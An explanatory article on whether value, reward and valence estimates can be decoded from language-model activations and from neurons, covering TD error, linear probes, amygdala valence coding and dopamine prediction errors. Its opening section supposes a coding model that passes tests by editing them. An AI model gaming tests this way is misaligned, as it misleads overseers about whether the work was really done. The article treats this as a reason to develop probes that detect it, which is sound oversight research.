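# Can value and reward estimates be read reliably from model activations?

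## Value, reward, valence and how they are read from activity

Animals and many trained AI systems appear to estimate how good their current situation is and to learn from errors in that estimate. Neuroscientists look for these estimates in the firing of brain cells, and AI researchers in a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The practical question is whether an observer can tell from such an estimate what the system is pursuing.

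The question matters for AI because developers train models on a score that is only a proxy for what they want. A coding model rewarded for passing tests may have learned to write working programs or to get tests to pass by any available route, and on most tasks its behavior would look the same either way. Suppose its internal estimate of success jumped when it found a way to edit the tests. An observer who could read that estimate would learn something that the finished program does not show. Whether this is possible depends first on what the estimate measures, which researchers describe with several overlapping terms.

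### Reward, value and prediction error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Reward is that score: a number the learner receives for an outcome, set by the environment, an experimenter or a grading program. Value is a forecast of reward. The value of a state s is the total reward the learner can expect from s onwards, with later reward usually counting for less:

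V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. The average depends on how the learner acts after s, so a state's value is always relative to a way of acting. For example, a chess position may be worth a lot to a master and very little to a beginner.

When the learner moves from state s to a new state s′ and receives reward r on the way, its reward prediction error is

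δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The first two terms give an updated estimate of the value of s, which replaces one step of prediction with what actually happened. The error is positive when things went better than V(s) predicted. The learner then moves V(s) part of the way towards the updated estimate. Reinforcement learning researchers call δ the temporal difference (TD) error because it compares predictions made at successive moments.

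A small example shows how reward, value and prediction error differ. Suppose a rat walks from a start box into a corridor, then reaches food worth 10, which ends the trial. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, let V(start) and V(corridor) begin at zero, and let each update change a value by half the error. On the first trial, entering the corridor produces no error (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0), and the food produces an error of 10, which raises V(corridor) to 5. On the second trial, entering the corridor produces an error of 4.5 (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) before the rat reaches the food, and V(start) rises to 2.25. The food now produces an error of only 5. After many trials, V(corridor) settles at 10 and V(start) at 9, and both errors fall to zero. If the experimenter then removes the food, the error at the end of the corridor is −10.

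When the trained rat eats, the reward is 10 and the prediction error is zero, while the value was already 10 one step earlier. A brain signal that doesn't respond to the expected meal is more likely to represent prediction error than reward.

Many learning systems have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates value. The prediction error trains both. The critic adjusts its estimates to reduce the error, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that were followed by a positive error. After training, the actor can usually run without the critic. The critic outputs its value estimate, so researchers can read it directly, but whether the actor also contains one is an empirical question.

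Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The training rule credits each answer with its reward minus a baseline, ideally the average reward the model earns on that prompt. If the model succeeds nine times in ten, a correct answer earns a credit of +0.1 and a wrong one −0.9. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, compare two common ways to get this baseline. The algorithm PPO trains a separate critic about as large as the language model, which roughly doubles the computing resources needed. GRPO instead averages the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. Choi, Ahn and colleagues propose reading the baseline from the language model's internal activity, which can only work if that activity already contains something like a value estimate.

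### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

For example, a coding model might have to repair a faulty program, which a script then tests, returning 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. That number is the reward. The expected value halfway through the job is the average reward to come, so if seven in ten continuations from that point would pass, it is 0.7.

The predicted verdict is a forecast of how a particular grader will judge one piece of work. In this case it equals the expected value, because the verdict is the only reward. The two would differ if more rewarded work followed, or if the reward came from somewhere else. The predicted verdict also differs from a forecast that the repair is correct, and published definitions of value differ on which of these they mean. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) describes value as the chance that the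 model's continuation will end in a correct answer, while Choi and colleagues treat it as the expected reward from the checking program. As long as the checker makes no mistakes, these quantities are equal on every example, so a readout fitted to such examples can't show which one it measures. They would differ on a broken program that the checker wrongly passes.

A preference is an ordering of options, such as which of two tasks the model takes when a user offers both. Values can produce preferences, but preferences do not give the values back. Xu and colleagues cite a standard result for an idealised agent that maximises reward while keeping some randomness in its choices:

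log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ

In this formula, π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, Q(s,a) is the value of taking that action, and τ sets how random the choices are. V is a slightly modified value that allows for this randomness. With τ = 1 and two actions worth 5 and 4, the agent picks the better one about 73% of the time. It does the same when the actions are worth 105 and 104. Its choices depend only on the difference between the values, so we can't tell from them whether the situation as a whole is good or bad. Xu and colleagues use the formula to motivate a search for value inside language models, not to prove that it is there, which seems appropriate.

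Emotional valence is whether something is good or bad for an animal, or whether a system represents it as good or bad. It can differ from value, which is expected future reward. A message announcing a death has negative valence, but a model asked to write the condolence letter may be almost certain to get a high mark. Valence also has a neutral point, which value lacks. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises every value by c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, without changing any choice. A positive value estimate therefore does not by itself mean "good". Valence also differs from salience, which is how important or intense something is. A signal that rises for both a feast and an electric shock tracks salience.

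### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights set during training, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The unit's output is called its activation. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed.

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of often thousands of numbers, called the hidden state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes how each layer reads this list and adds its own output to it. The hidden state at any depth is therefore the starting list plus everything earlier layers have added, so a value estimate added by an early layer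 could still be readable many layers later.

"Neuron" has two meanings here. Xu and colleagues use it for one coordinate of the hidden state, but it can also mean one unit inside a layer's feed-forward block, the part that processes each token separately. Single units are natural to inspect in the feed-forward block because a simple function acts on each one individually. Barez and colleagues explain that in the hidden state, however, no operation singles out one coordinate over another, and a concept may lie along any direction.

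A direction is a weighted combination of activations. If a direction gives weights 0.6 and 0.8 to two activations with values 3 and 1, the reading along it is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A long list of activations has room for many directions that barely interfere with one another, and one influential hypothesis holds that models use this to represent more concepts than they have activations. Barez and colleagues argue from the evidence that the idea that concepts correspond to directions is a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

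Recordings from brains are much less complete. Modern equipment captures hundreds or thousands of cells at once, a tiny fraction of even a mouse's brain. Each electrode picks up voltage changes from whatever cells lie near it. As *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) describes, software then filters the signal, marks the spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send), and sorts them by shape into groups, each presumably from one cell. Researchers smooth the spikes into firing rates and usually average them over repeated trials. The result, like a hidden state, is a list with one number per neuron.

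Another technique, calcium imaging, films a fluorescent marker that brightens when a cell is active. *INTENSE* (2026), which presents a method for analysing such films, lists imperfect timing and the marker's slow response among the limits on what they can resolve. This blur is a problem for value research because a prediction error is brief, while a value can persist for as long as the animal waits.

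A researcher can record every activation in an artificial network exactly, rerun the same input, and change a single number to see what happens, but this does not establish what the activations represent.

### The linear probe

To find out whether activations carry some quantity, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a label from them. The simplest kind is linear:

score = w·h + b

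A linear probe computes the score w · h + b, where h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations. To find w and b, the researcher records activations in situations with known labels and fits the values that bring the scores closest to those labels. A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples perfectly by chance, so it has to be tested on examples that weren't used in the fitting.

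*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) trains a probe to predict a score from a language model's hidden state, using 80% of the examples for training and 20% for testing. In the last third of the layers, the probe at its best accounts for more than 85% of the variation in the scores. But the hidden states come from the tokens that state each score in the prompt, so the probe recovers a reward just given to the model, which is far easier to find than a value the model has computed.

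Choi and colleagues attempt a harder task, predicting how often a model will succeed on a given prompt. The true rate is unknown, so they have the model answer each prompt several times, and a program marks each answer 0 or 1. The label for each answer is the average mark of the *other* answers to the same prompt. Leaving out the answer's own mark keeps the probe from learning to grade that answer instead of estimating the prompt's success rate. The inputs are hidden states from the end of the prompt and the end of the model's reasoning, plus some measures of how uncertain the model was about its next token, so the probe doesn't rely on activations alone. On held-out prompts, it was competitive with a separately trained critic and often more accurate.

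Research in this area often uses two test scores, correlation and AUROC. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the probe's scores and the true labels rise and fall together. AUROC is used for yes-or-no labels and is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.4 to two problems the model went on to solve, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two it failed. There are four ways to pair a solved problem with a failed one, and the solved problem scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Neuroscientists use the same measure for how well a single neuron's firing rate separates two conditions.

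Neither score measures whether the predictions are accurate in absolute terms. Halving every prediction leaves both unchanged, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 may still output 0.4 where the true chance of success is 0.8. A measure of average error, which Choi and colleagues also report, is therefore useful. The form of the probe also matters, because a more flexible probe may compute more of the estimate itself instead of reading it from the activations. Xu and colleagues, for example, use a small two-layer network, which is more flexible than a linear formula.

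Even an excellent probe score does not show that the model uses the signal, because a probe will pick up any pattern that accompanies the label. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that removing features that only a truthfulness probe relied on changed a model's answers far less than removing features that both the probe and the model relied on.

### Dedicated neurons and mixed populations

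A set of neurons could represent value in two broad ways. In one, some neurons are dedicated, each responding almost entirely to a single variable, so an observer who finds the right neuron can read value directly from its activity. In the other, neurons have mixed selectivity, which means each responds to several variables at once. An observer can then interpret any one neuron's activity only from the joint activity of many neurons, called a population code.

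Suppose an animal is looking at a lamp, and one of its cells fires at a rate equal to value plus brightness while another fires at a rate equal to value minus brightness. A rate of 5 in the first cell could mean high value in the dark or low value in strong light, and there is no way to tell which from that cell alone. Adding the two rates cancels the brightness and leaves twice the value, so value can be read exactly from the pair even though neither cell's rate depends on value alone.

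A linear probe can decode value whether it is encoded by a dedicated neuron or a mixed population. The probe puts nearly all its weight on the dedicated neuron in the first case and spreads it across many neurons in the second. Successful decoding is therefore no evidence that value cells exist. Bayones and colleagues make the same point about brain recordings in general, where cleanly separable readouts can coexist with cells whose responses form a continuum rather than distinct classes.

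The difference between dedicated and mixed neurons matters most when intervening. Silencing a mixed neuron disturbs every signal it helps to carry, so any later change in behaviour is hard to attribute to value. Silencing a dedicated neuron avoids this problem because it removes only one signal. Experiments have to determine which arrangement a brain uses for good and bad, and much of the relevant work is on the amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain.

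## Dedicated neurons and mixed populations in the amygdala

Most of this work concerns the basolateral amygdala, which receives signals from all the senses and sends signals to many regions that control approach and avoidance. Neuroscientists have known for about twenty years that activity there depends on whether a sight or sound predicts something good or bad, but they disagree about how individual cells contribute. Some experiments suggest that separate neurons encode positive and negative valence, while others suggest that nearly every cell mixes valence with other information.

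### Sorting cells by where they project

The case for dedicated cells rests largely on anatomy. Some basolateral neurons project to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in pursuing rewards, and others to the central amygdala, which helps to produce fear responses. In *A Circuit Mechanism for Differentiating Positive and Negative Associations*, Namburi, Beyeler and colleagues (2015) used light to silence the neurons that project to the medial part of the central amygdala. This made mice worse at learning to fear a cue and better at learning that a cue meant reward. Damage to a general learning mechanism should make both kinds of learning worse, so the improvement suggests that these cells normally work against reward learning.

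Silencing cells shows what they contribute to behaviour but not what they signal from moment to moment. In *Divergent Routing of Positive and Negative Information from the Amygdala*, Beyeler, Namburi and colleagues (2016) therefore recorded from the amygdala in 21 mice. The mice learned to lick after a tone that preceded a drop of sugar water and to hold back after another tone that preceded a drop of bitter quinine.

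Electrode recordings don't show where a neuron's axon ends, so the researchers used two viruses to identify each neuron's target. They injected one into a target region such as the nucleus accumbens, where it entered the axon endings and carried an enzyme back to the cell bodies. They injected the other into the basolateral amygdala, carrying the gene for a light-sensitive channel. Only cells containing the enzyme can make this channel. At the end of each recording session, the researchers flashed a light next to the electrode. They classified neurons that fired within 9 milliseconds for the accumbens group, or 6 for the others, as light-sensitive and therefore as projecting to the chosen target. Tests in brain slices had shown that cells excited only by light-sensitive neighbours take at least 10 milliseconds to respond.

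Half of the 1,626 recorded neurons responded to at least one tone. Of the full sample, 28% responded only to the sugar tone, 9% only to the quinine tone and 13% to both in the same direction. Only 12 neurons, less than 1%, responded to the two tones in opposite directions. The simplest kind of valence cell, which fires more for good and less for bad, was almost absent, although a cell that is nearly silent at rest cannot fire much less.

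Beyeler and colleagues used a looser definition. They counted a neuron as positive if the sugar tone excited it or the quinine tone inhibited it, and as negative in the reverse cases.

| Where the neurons project | Neurons recorded | Neurons coding valence | Positive among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded neurons | 1,626 | 605 | 310 (51%) |
| Nucleus accumbens | 38 | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| Central amygdala | 33 | 13 | 4 (31%) |
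| Ventral hippocampus | 39 | 21 | 9 (43%) |

The projection target clearly matters, but it is a poor predictor of what a single cell codes. Only 12 of the 38 accumbens neurons coded positive valence, so assuming that a randomly chosen one did would be wrong about two times in three. The 9 to 4 split is also weak evidence, because 13 cells drawn from an even mix of positive and negative would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. Response size is better evidence for the central amygdala group, which responded more strongly to the quinine tone than to the sugar tone and differed from every other group in this respect.

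Stimulation experiments can mislead about what neurons code. Activating the ventral hippocampus pathway makes mice more anxious, yet its neurons coded positive and negative learned valence about equally often. An experimenter who had only stimulated them would probably have concluded that they code negative valence.

Axons also branch, and the amygdala neurons that project to the accumbens had fibres in the central amygdala at 57% of their density in the accumbens. Some of those fibres were only passing through. When measured with a marker for synapses, the contacts where one neuron signals to another, the density in the central amygdala was 20% of that in the accumbens. One spike from such a cell can still reach both a region associated with reward and one associated with fear.

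### Sorting cells by their genes

*Antagonistic negative and positive neurons of the basolateral amygdala* (2016) used gene expression to distinguish two groups of excitatory neurons, one for each valence, which lie in different parts of the region and inhibit each other. Such cells would be ideal for reading valence, because an observer could find them by a marker gene and then record their activity. However, Beyeler, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Organization of Valence-Encoding and Projection-Defined Neurons in the Basolateral Amygdala*, found positive and negative cells intermingled throughout the region, with neurons that project to different targets spread in overlapping gradients.

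In *Genetically- and spatially-defined basolateral amygdala neurons control food consumption and social interaction*, Lim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) classified neurons by gene expression before studying their role in valence. They measured gene expression in single cells from four mouse brains and sorted the basolateral amygdala's excitatory neurons into 11 clusters. They then chose three marker genes, each covering two or three clusters, and used calcium imaging to record the marked cells' activity in freely moving mice.

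Cells with the marker Lypd1 appeared to signal positive valence. Of the 42 whose firing clearly depended on the mouse's distance from food, 29 were most active within 5 centimetres of it, where mice usually ate. Activating the Lypd1 cells with light made hungry mice eat more, and silencing them made the mice eat less. The results for cells with the marker Rspo2 fit earlier work linking them to negative valence. Their activity did not rise near food or another mouse, and activating them reduced eating. Silencing them did not increase eating, so although they can suppress feeding, they may not normally affect it.

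The third group, marked by Etv1, was mixed. Foot shocks activated 42% of its cells, and about the same share were most active close to an unfamiliar mouse. To check whether these were two separate sets of cells, Lim and colleagues tested the same neurons in both situations. Activity rose in both for 44% of the neurons, only near the other mouse for 16%, and only during shocks for 22%. These cells may signal salience, since a stranger and a shock are both important to a mouse, although food is important too, and the Etv1 cells tuned to food were most often active far from it. Another possible explanation is that meeting a stranger is partly unpleasant.

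Even in the positive group, the Lypd1 cells, foot shocks activated 29% of cells. The gene therefore identifies a group whose combined activity promotes eating, but it does not indicate what any one cell is responding to.

### Cells that change roles

If a neuron's type fixed its valence, the neuron should keep that valence when the animal learns something new. Zhang and Li (2018), in *Population coding of valence in the basolateral amygdala*, tested this by following the same neurons through learning in six thirsty mice. Before training, a drop of water excited 25% of 756 neurons, and a puff of air to the face excited 19%. Among the neurons that responded to either, 47% responded only to water, 31% only to the puff and 22% to both. Zhang and Li suggest that the neurons that responded to both may signal salience. At this stage, the region seems to contain intermingled positive, negative and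 other cells.

The mice then learned that a low tone predicted water and a high tone predicted the puff. The share of neurons that responded to both a tone and its outcome more than doubled, from about 5%. Across the whole population, the activity pattern for the low tone became more like the pattern for water and less like the pattern for the high tone.

Next, Zhang and Li swapped the outcomes without warning. Changes in the population's response to each tone closely tracked changes in the animals' licking and blinking, with correlations above 0.95, and usually came slightly earlier. Individual cells were much less consistent. Of the neurons that had responded to both water and the tone predicting it, only 25% responded to water and its new tone after the swap. The figure for the air puff was 39%. Anyone using a single cell to track whether the animal expected water would probably have lost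 the signal within one session.

Zhang and Li also trained linear decoders, which work like the linear probes used on language models, to tell the reward tone from the punishment tone. The decoders were accurate on trials before the swap and after the mice had relearned, but less accurate just after the swap. The tones sounded the same throughout, so accuracy should not have dropped if the decoders had relied only on pitch. They must have relied at least partly on signals of the expected outcome.

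Kyriazi (2020), in *Multidimensional coding by neurons of the basolateral amygdala and prefrontal cortex*, found that valence cells in rats were no more common than chance would produce. If cells respond to cues at random, a few will respond to good cues and not to bad ones, and they will look like valence cells. Kyriazi could still decode valence from the population. These results seem to conflict with the recordings by Beyeler and colleagues partly because the definitions differ. With only one tone for each outcome, a cell that responds to a single tone counts as coding valence. How specialised the cells look may also depend on where the electrode is placed. In Kyriazi's recordings, neurons in the lateral part of the basolateral amygdala coded few features of the task through large changes in firing, while neurons in the basal part coded many features through small ones.

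The same issue arises in primates. In *Multidimensional Neural Selectivity in the Primate Amygdala*, Putnam and Gothard (2019) recorded 308 neurons in two macaques that watched pairs of videos and chose between them for juice. The videos in each session showed three unfamiliar monkeys and three objects. In each category, one item was worth eight drops, one three drops and one nothing, so the researchers could separate value from category. They also tracked the animals' eyes to match each burst of firing to the video being watched.

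Of the 308 neurons, 255 responded selectively to at least one of four things: task events, the item's category or value, the individual item, or faces and eyes. Two thirds of these responded to more than one. Only 38 neurons, or 12% of the sample, were selective for value regardless of category. More neurons responded to all four than would be expected if the responses were independent, and Putnam and Gothard take this as a sign that broad responses are a real property of the region. But more neurons than expected also responded to none. Both results could arise if some cells fire more reliably than others and are therefore more likely to reach significance in every test.

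### What two mixed cells reveal and a product cell hides

In the lamp example above, a value could be read from two mixed cells together but not from either alone. The same arithmetic applies when the second variable is stimulus identity, and it also shows when a linear readout fails.

Let v be valence (+1 for good, −1 for bad) and s be the identity of a tone (+1 for high, −1 for low). If an experimenter sometimes swaps the tones' outcomes, as Zhang and Li did, all four combinations of v and s occur. Relative to their resting rates, cell A fires at v + s, cell B at v − s, and cell C at v × s.

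| Situation | v | s | A = v + s | B = v − s | Average of A and B | C = v × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, high tone | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Good, low tone | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Bad, high tone | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Bad, low tone | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The average of A and B equals v in every row, and half their difference equals s, so a linear probe could recover both v and s.

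Cell C is different. It fires at +1 for a good high tone and for a bad low one, so it carries no information about valence unless the observer also knows the tone. Suppose there is a cell D that fires s and so reports the tone perfectly. A linear readout of the two cells has the form

score = w₁C + w₂D + b

C and D both average zero over the two good situations, so the average score there is b. The average over the two bad situations is also b. Therefore, no choice of weights can score both good situations above both bad ones, and if all four situations are equally common, the AUROC is exactly 0.5. But C × D equals v in every row, so a probe that can multiply C and D would read valence without error. When a linear probe fails, the signal may still be present in the activations in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

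A product cell can also make an unreliable readout appear accurate. If the experimenter plays only high tones, C equals v, so a probe that reads C has an AUROC of 1. When the low tone is played, the same probe is wrong every time. Experimenters can catch this by fitting the probe in some conditions and testing it in others.

Neuroscientists describe such differences by their representational geometry, the arrangement of a population's activity patterns in a space where each neuron's firing rate is one axis. With only cells A and B, the four situations form the corners of a square. A straight line can separate good from bad, or high from low, but it can't separate the diagonal pair where valence and tone match from the pair where they don't. Adding cell C raises one diagonal pair out of the plane and lowers the other, so the four points form a tetrahedron, and a flat surface can split them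 into any two groups. The extra dimension helps an animal whose best action depends on a combination of circumstances, but it also means that a readout fitted in one circumstance may not work in another.

Putnam and Gothard found that 11 of the 308 cells they recorded in two macaques (3.6%) had responses that depended on the combination of category and value but not on either one alone. They reserve the term "mixed selectivity" for these cells. Another 51 responded to the combination and also to category or value separately. Most of the mixing in this region may therefore be of the convenient, additive kind, though this is a small sample for a general claim.

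### Valence and trembling in the virtual burrow

O'Neill, Posani and colleagues (2024) examined the geometry directly in *The representational geometry of emotional states in basolateral amygdala*, and measured more than valence. They used a virtual burrow, described in *A virtual burrow assay for head–fixed mice* (Fink, Axel and Schoonover, 2019). It holds a mouse's head still, as imaging requires, while simulating the threshold of a burrow, where the mouse can come out or retreat inside. The mice need no training to use it. O'Neill and colleagues presented neutral and aversive stimuli. The aversive ones made the mice tremble, which the researchers treated as a sign of fear, and withdraw into the burrow, which they treated as flight to safety.

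O'Neill and colleagues then silenced the basolateral amygdala chemogenetically, which means making its cells sensitive to a drug that shuts them down. The mice still trembled and withdrew, but they now reacted to aversive and neutral stimuli alike. The region therefore does not issue the commands for these movements, and the researchers conclude that it signals valence. The conclusion about valence is less well supported, because silencing the whole region also removes any information it carries about which stimulus is present, and a mouse without that information would also treat the stimuli alike.

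The researchers recorded the cells with two-photon imaging, a form of calcium imaging with finer resolution. Individual neurons typically responded to some mixture of the stimulus's identity, its valence, trembling and being in the burrow, though a few looked specialised. An earlier summary by O'Neill and colleagues reports that the population still represented these variables when the specialised-looking cells were excluded from the analysis, so the readout did not depend on those cells. A later abstract on the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's seminar page describes the mixing as linear, like that of cells A and B.

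The population was much more orderly than its individual neurons. Its patterns for valence, trembling and safety occupied relatively few dimensions, so a readout of each could generalise from some conditions to others. A readout of the product cell would fail this test. Generalisation is also stronger evidence than successful decoding alone, because a readout that had only memorised the individual stimuli would not be expected to work in new conditions.

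O'Neill and colleagues also found that valence and trembling had orthogonal coding directions. A variable's coding direction lists how much each cell's firing rate changes when that variable increases by one unit. For cells A and B, a unit of valence adds (1, 1) and a unit of s adds (1, −1). Two directions are orthogonal, or at right angles, when the products of their matching entries sum to zero, and here 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. A readout along the valence direction therefore stays the same when s changes.

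An observer can recover valence even when the coding directions are not orthogonal, but the readout is less reliable when they are nearly parallel. Suppose cell B fired v + 0.9s instead. The observer could still compute valence as 10B − 9A, but real neurons are noisy, and the large opposing weights amplify the noise. If each cell's rate carries an independent random error of typical size 1, the error in this readout is √(10² + 9²), or about 13.5, far larger than a signal of 1. For the orthogonal pair, the error in the simple average is only about 0.7.

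Trembling is an especially useful second variable because it normally accompanies bad stimuli, so a carelessly fitted readout could track trembling and be mistaken for a readout of valence. In this population, the two signals can vary separately. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Decoding emotion* (2025), Daniel Salzman, who co-wrote the study, says this benefits the animal by letting it track whether it is afraid independently of whether the situation is threatening. He adds that showing such a readout is possible does not show that cells receiving these signals perform it. Nobody has yet shown that they do in a behaving animal, and Salzman says that doing so will take better methods.

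### How both sides can be right

A simple task can make a mixed cell look dedicated. If an experimenter plays only the high tone, cell A fires v + 1, which changes only with valence. If one tone predicts sugar and another predicts quinine, then pitch, expected taste and valence all change together, so a cell tuned to any of them can look like a valence cell. Putnam and Gothard suspect that some of the amygdala's well-known "face cells" and "eye cells" look dedicated for the same reason. According to Salzman, "If you measure or manipulate enough variables, you often see mixed selectivity."

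Changing the task can also change the neural code. In *Risk reshapes amygdala representation of choice* (Piantadosi, Coden and colleagues, 2025), animals chose between a large reward that risked punishment and a small, safe one. The risk produced new patterns of activity in the basolateral amygdala, and the animals' choices depended on them. Classifying cells only in a task without the risk would have missed these patterns. Other recordings suggest that the region represents much more than good and bad. *State-dependent encoding of exploratory behaviour in the amygdala* (2021) describes orthogonal pairs of cell groups for exploring a space and for exploring another animal.

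Even so, cell types differ in how they respond to valence. If neurons mixed their inputs entirely at random, those projecting to the nucleus accumbens would favor positive valence about as often as other neurons, but they don't. Most plausibly, a neuron's type biases its response to valence without determining what else it responds to.

A bias is enough to explain the stimulation experiments. In a hypothetical group of 100 neurons of one type, each fires at a rate of v + s or v − s, assigned at random, so no neuron's rate depends on valence (v) alone. If an experimenter uses light to raise every rate by 1, the average rate, which is a good readout of v, also rises by 1. An observer could read s by adding up the rates of the v + s cells, subtracting those of the v − s cells, and dividing by 100. The light raises both sets, so most of its effect cancels, and this readout typically shifts by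 only about 0.1. The rest of the brain would therefore receive a nearly pure change in the valence signal, although the group contains no pure valence cell. This can explain how Lim and colleagues made mice eat more by activating a group in which more than a quarter of the cells also responded to shocks.

### Recruitment by rhythm

If a cell's type only biases its response, something else must help determine which cells become active on a given occasion. *Basolateral amygdala neurons await oscillatory recruitment into valence-relevant ensembles* (Amaya, He and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) proposes that rhythm is one factor. Neurons in a region often become more and less excitable together, which produces waves of electrical activity. In the basolateral amygdala, strong slow waves (2 to 6 per second) accompany fear, and faster ones (7 to 12 per second) accompany safety. The study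 tested whether the two rhythms recruit different cells.

Amaya and colleagues used light to drive inhibitory neurons, which help to set the rhythm, at either 4 or 8 pulses per second while filming 275 cells in six mice. The slower rhythm preferentially activated 35 cells, the faster one activated 72, and another 70 responded to both. These differences existed before the mice had learned anything about danger or safety in the experiment. In brain slices, the researchers then fed single neurons a current whose frequency rose from 1 to 20 cycles per second. The frequency at which a neuron fired most readily depended on where it projected and on whether it had been active when the mouse learned to fear a place or when the mouse later learned that the place was safe.

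Finally, the researchers drove the rhythms in trained mice. They had genetically labelled the cells active during fear learning in some animals and during safety learning in others. Stimulation at the matching rhythm reactivated more of the labelled cells than stimulation at the other rhythm. The same was true in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a region linked to fear that receives signals from the amygdala, but not in the nucleus accumbens.

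Light-driven rhythms are more regular than natural ones, and 40% of the responsive cells responded to both rhythms alike. The experiment also does not cover the whole range from bad to good, because learning that a place is safe is not the same as expecting a reward. Still, the result shows one way the same neuron could contribute to a valence signal at one moment and not at another. A readout fitted while an animal is afraid may therefore give weight to cells that contribute little once the animal feels safe, so the readout should be tested in both states.

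## Reward value and prediction error in dopamine and primate neurons

Most amygdala cells respond to other things as well as valence, so an observer can learn little from any one of them. Dopamine neurons are the strongest candidates for cells dedicated to reward, and Xu and colleagues borrow their name for certain neurons in language models. They lie mainly in two neighbouring regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, and send dopamine to regions involved in motivation, including the nucleus accumbens. In early recordings, most of them responded to reward in the same way. If dopamine neurons were really this uniform, recording from one could show whether events were going better or worse than an animal expected.

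### Unexpected, expected and missing juice

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light came on, and the neurons fired in response to the light and no longer responded to the juice.

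Sometimes the trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice. The neurons still fired at the light, but their firing dropped well below its resting rate when the juice should have come. More than a second had passed since the light with no other signal in between, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when the juice was due.

The prediction error equation, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), gives all of these responses. Let the juice be worth 10 and, for simplicity, let γ be 1.

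| Event | Reward r | Value after, V(s′) | Value before, V(s) | Error δ | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before learning | 10 | 0 | 0 | +10 | Burst |
| Light, after learning | 0 | 10 | 0 | +10 | Burst |
| Expected juice | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | No change |
| Juice fails to come | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 | Dip |

The burst at the light persists because no earlier cue predicts the light, so value stays near zero until the light appears. A cell that signalled value would have stayed active from the light until the juice came.

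Each kind of response appeared in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not produce the bursts, which is evidence against the idea that the bursts signal salience. However, novel stimuli did produce bursts the first few times they were presented.

Later work suggests that the signal reflects what a reward is worth to the animal. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, gave two monkeys 12 different amounts of juice at unpredictable moments while recording 37 neurons. They had measured each animal's utility function, which describes how much each amount is worth to it. The later part of the neurons' response followed this function closely, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.97. The review *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (2010) reports that dopamine responses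 to a cue do not distinguish a likely small reward from an unlikely large one when the expected value is the same, which is roughly how an observer would want a dedicated value signal to behave.

### Cells that expect different amounts

In the classic theory, all dopamine neurons carry the same error because they compare the outcome with the same average prediction. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) tested an idea from AI research, distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system learns many predictions that together describe the whole range of possible rewards.

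The predictions differ because the relative weight given to positive and negative errors varies across channels. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. In a balanced channel, which weights both kinds of error equally, the prediction V settles at the average, 5. In an optimistic channel, where positive errors count three times as much as negative ones, it settles where 3 × (10 − V) = V, which is 7.5. In a pessimistic channel, with those weights reversed, it settles at 2.5. A reward of 5 then produces an error of −2.5 in the optimistic channel, +2.5 in the pessimistic one and zero in the balanced one. If the cue had always led to a reward of 5, all three predictions would have settled at 5, so the spread of predictions distinguishes a gamble from a certain reward with the same average.

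Dabney and colleagues looked for this pattern in mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. When the reward was 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired significantly above their resting rate and 10 fired significantly below it. The split also appeared within a single mouse, where 6 of 16 cells fired above their resting rate and 5 fired below it. Each cell has a reversal point, the reward size at which its response changes from a decrease in firing to an increase. Reversal points estimated from half of the trials correlated at 0.58 with those estimated from the other half, so the differences between cells were not just noise.

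In a second task, odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Of 31 neurons, 10 were significantly optimistic about the 50% odour and 9 were significantly pessimistic, while chance would produce about 3 in total. The theory also predicts that cells that respond more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones should have higher reversal points. The recorded cells matched this prediction, which is harder to satisfy by accident.

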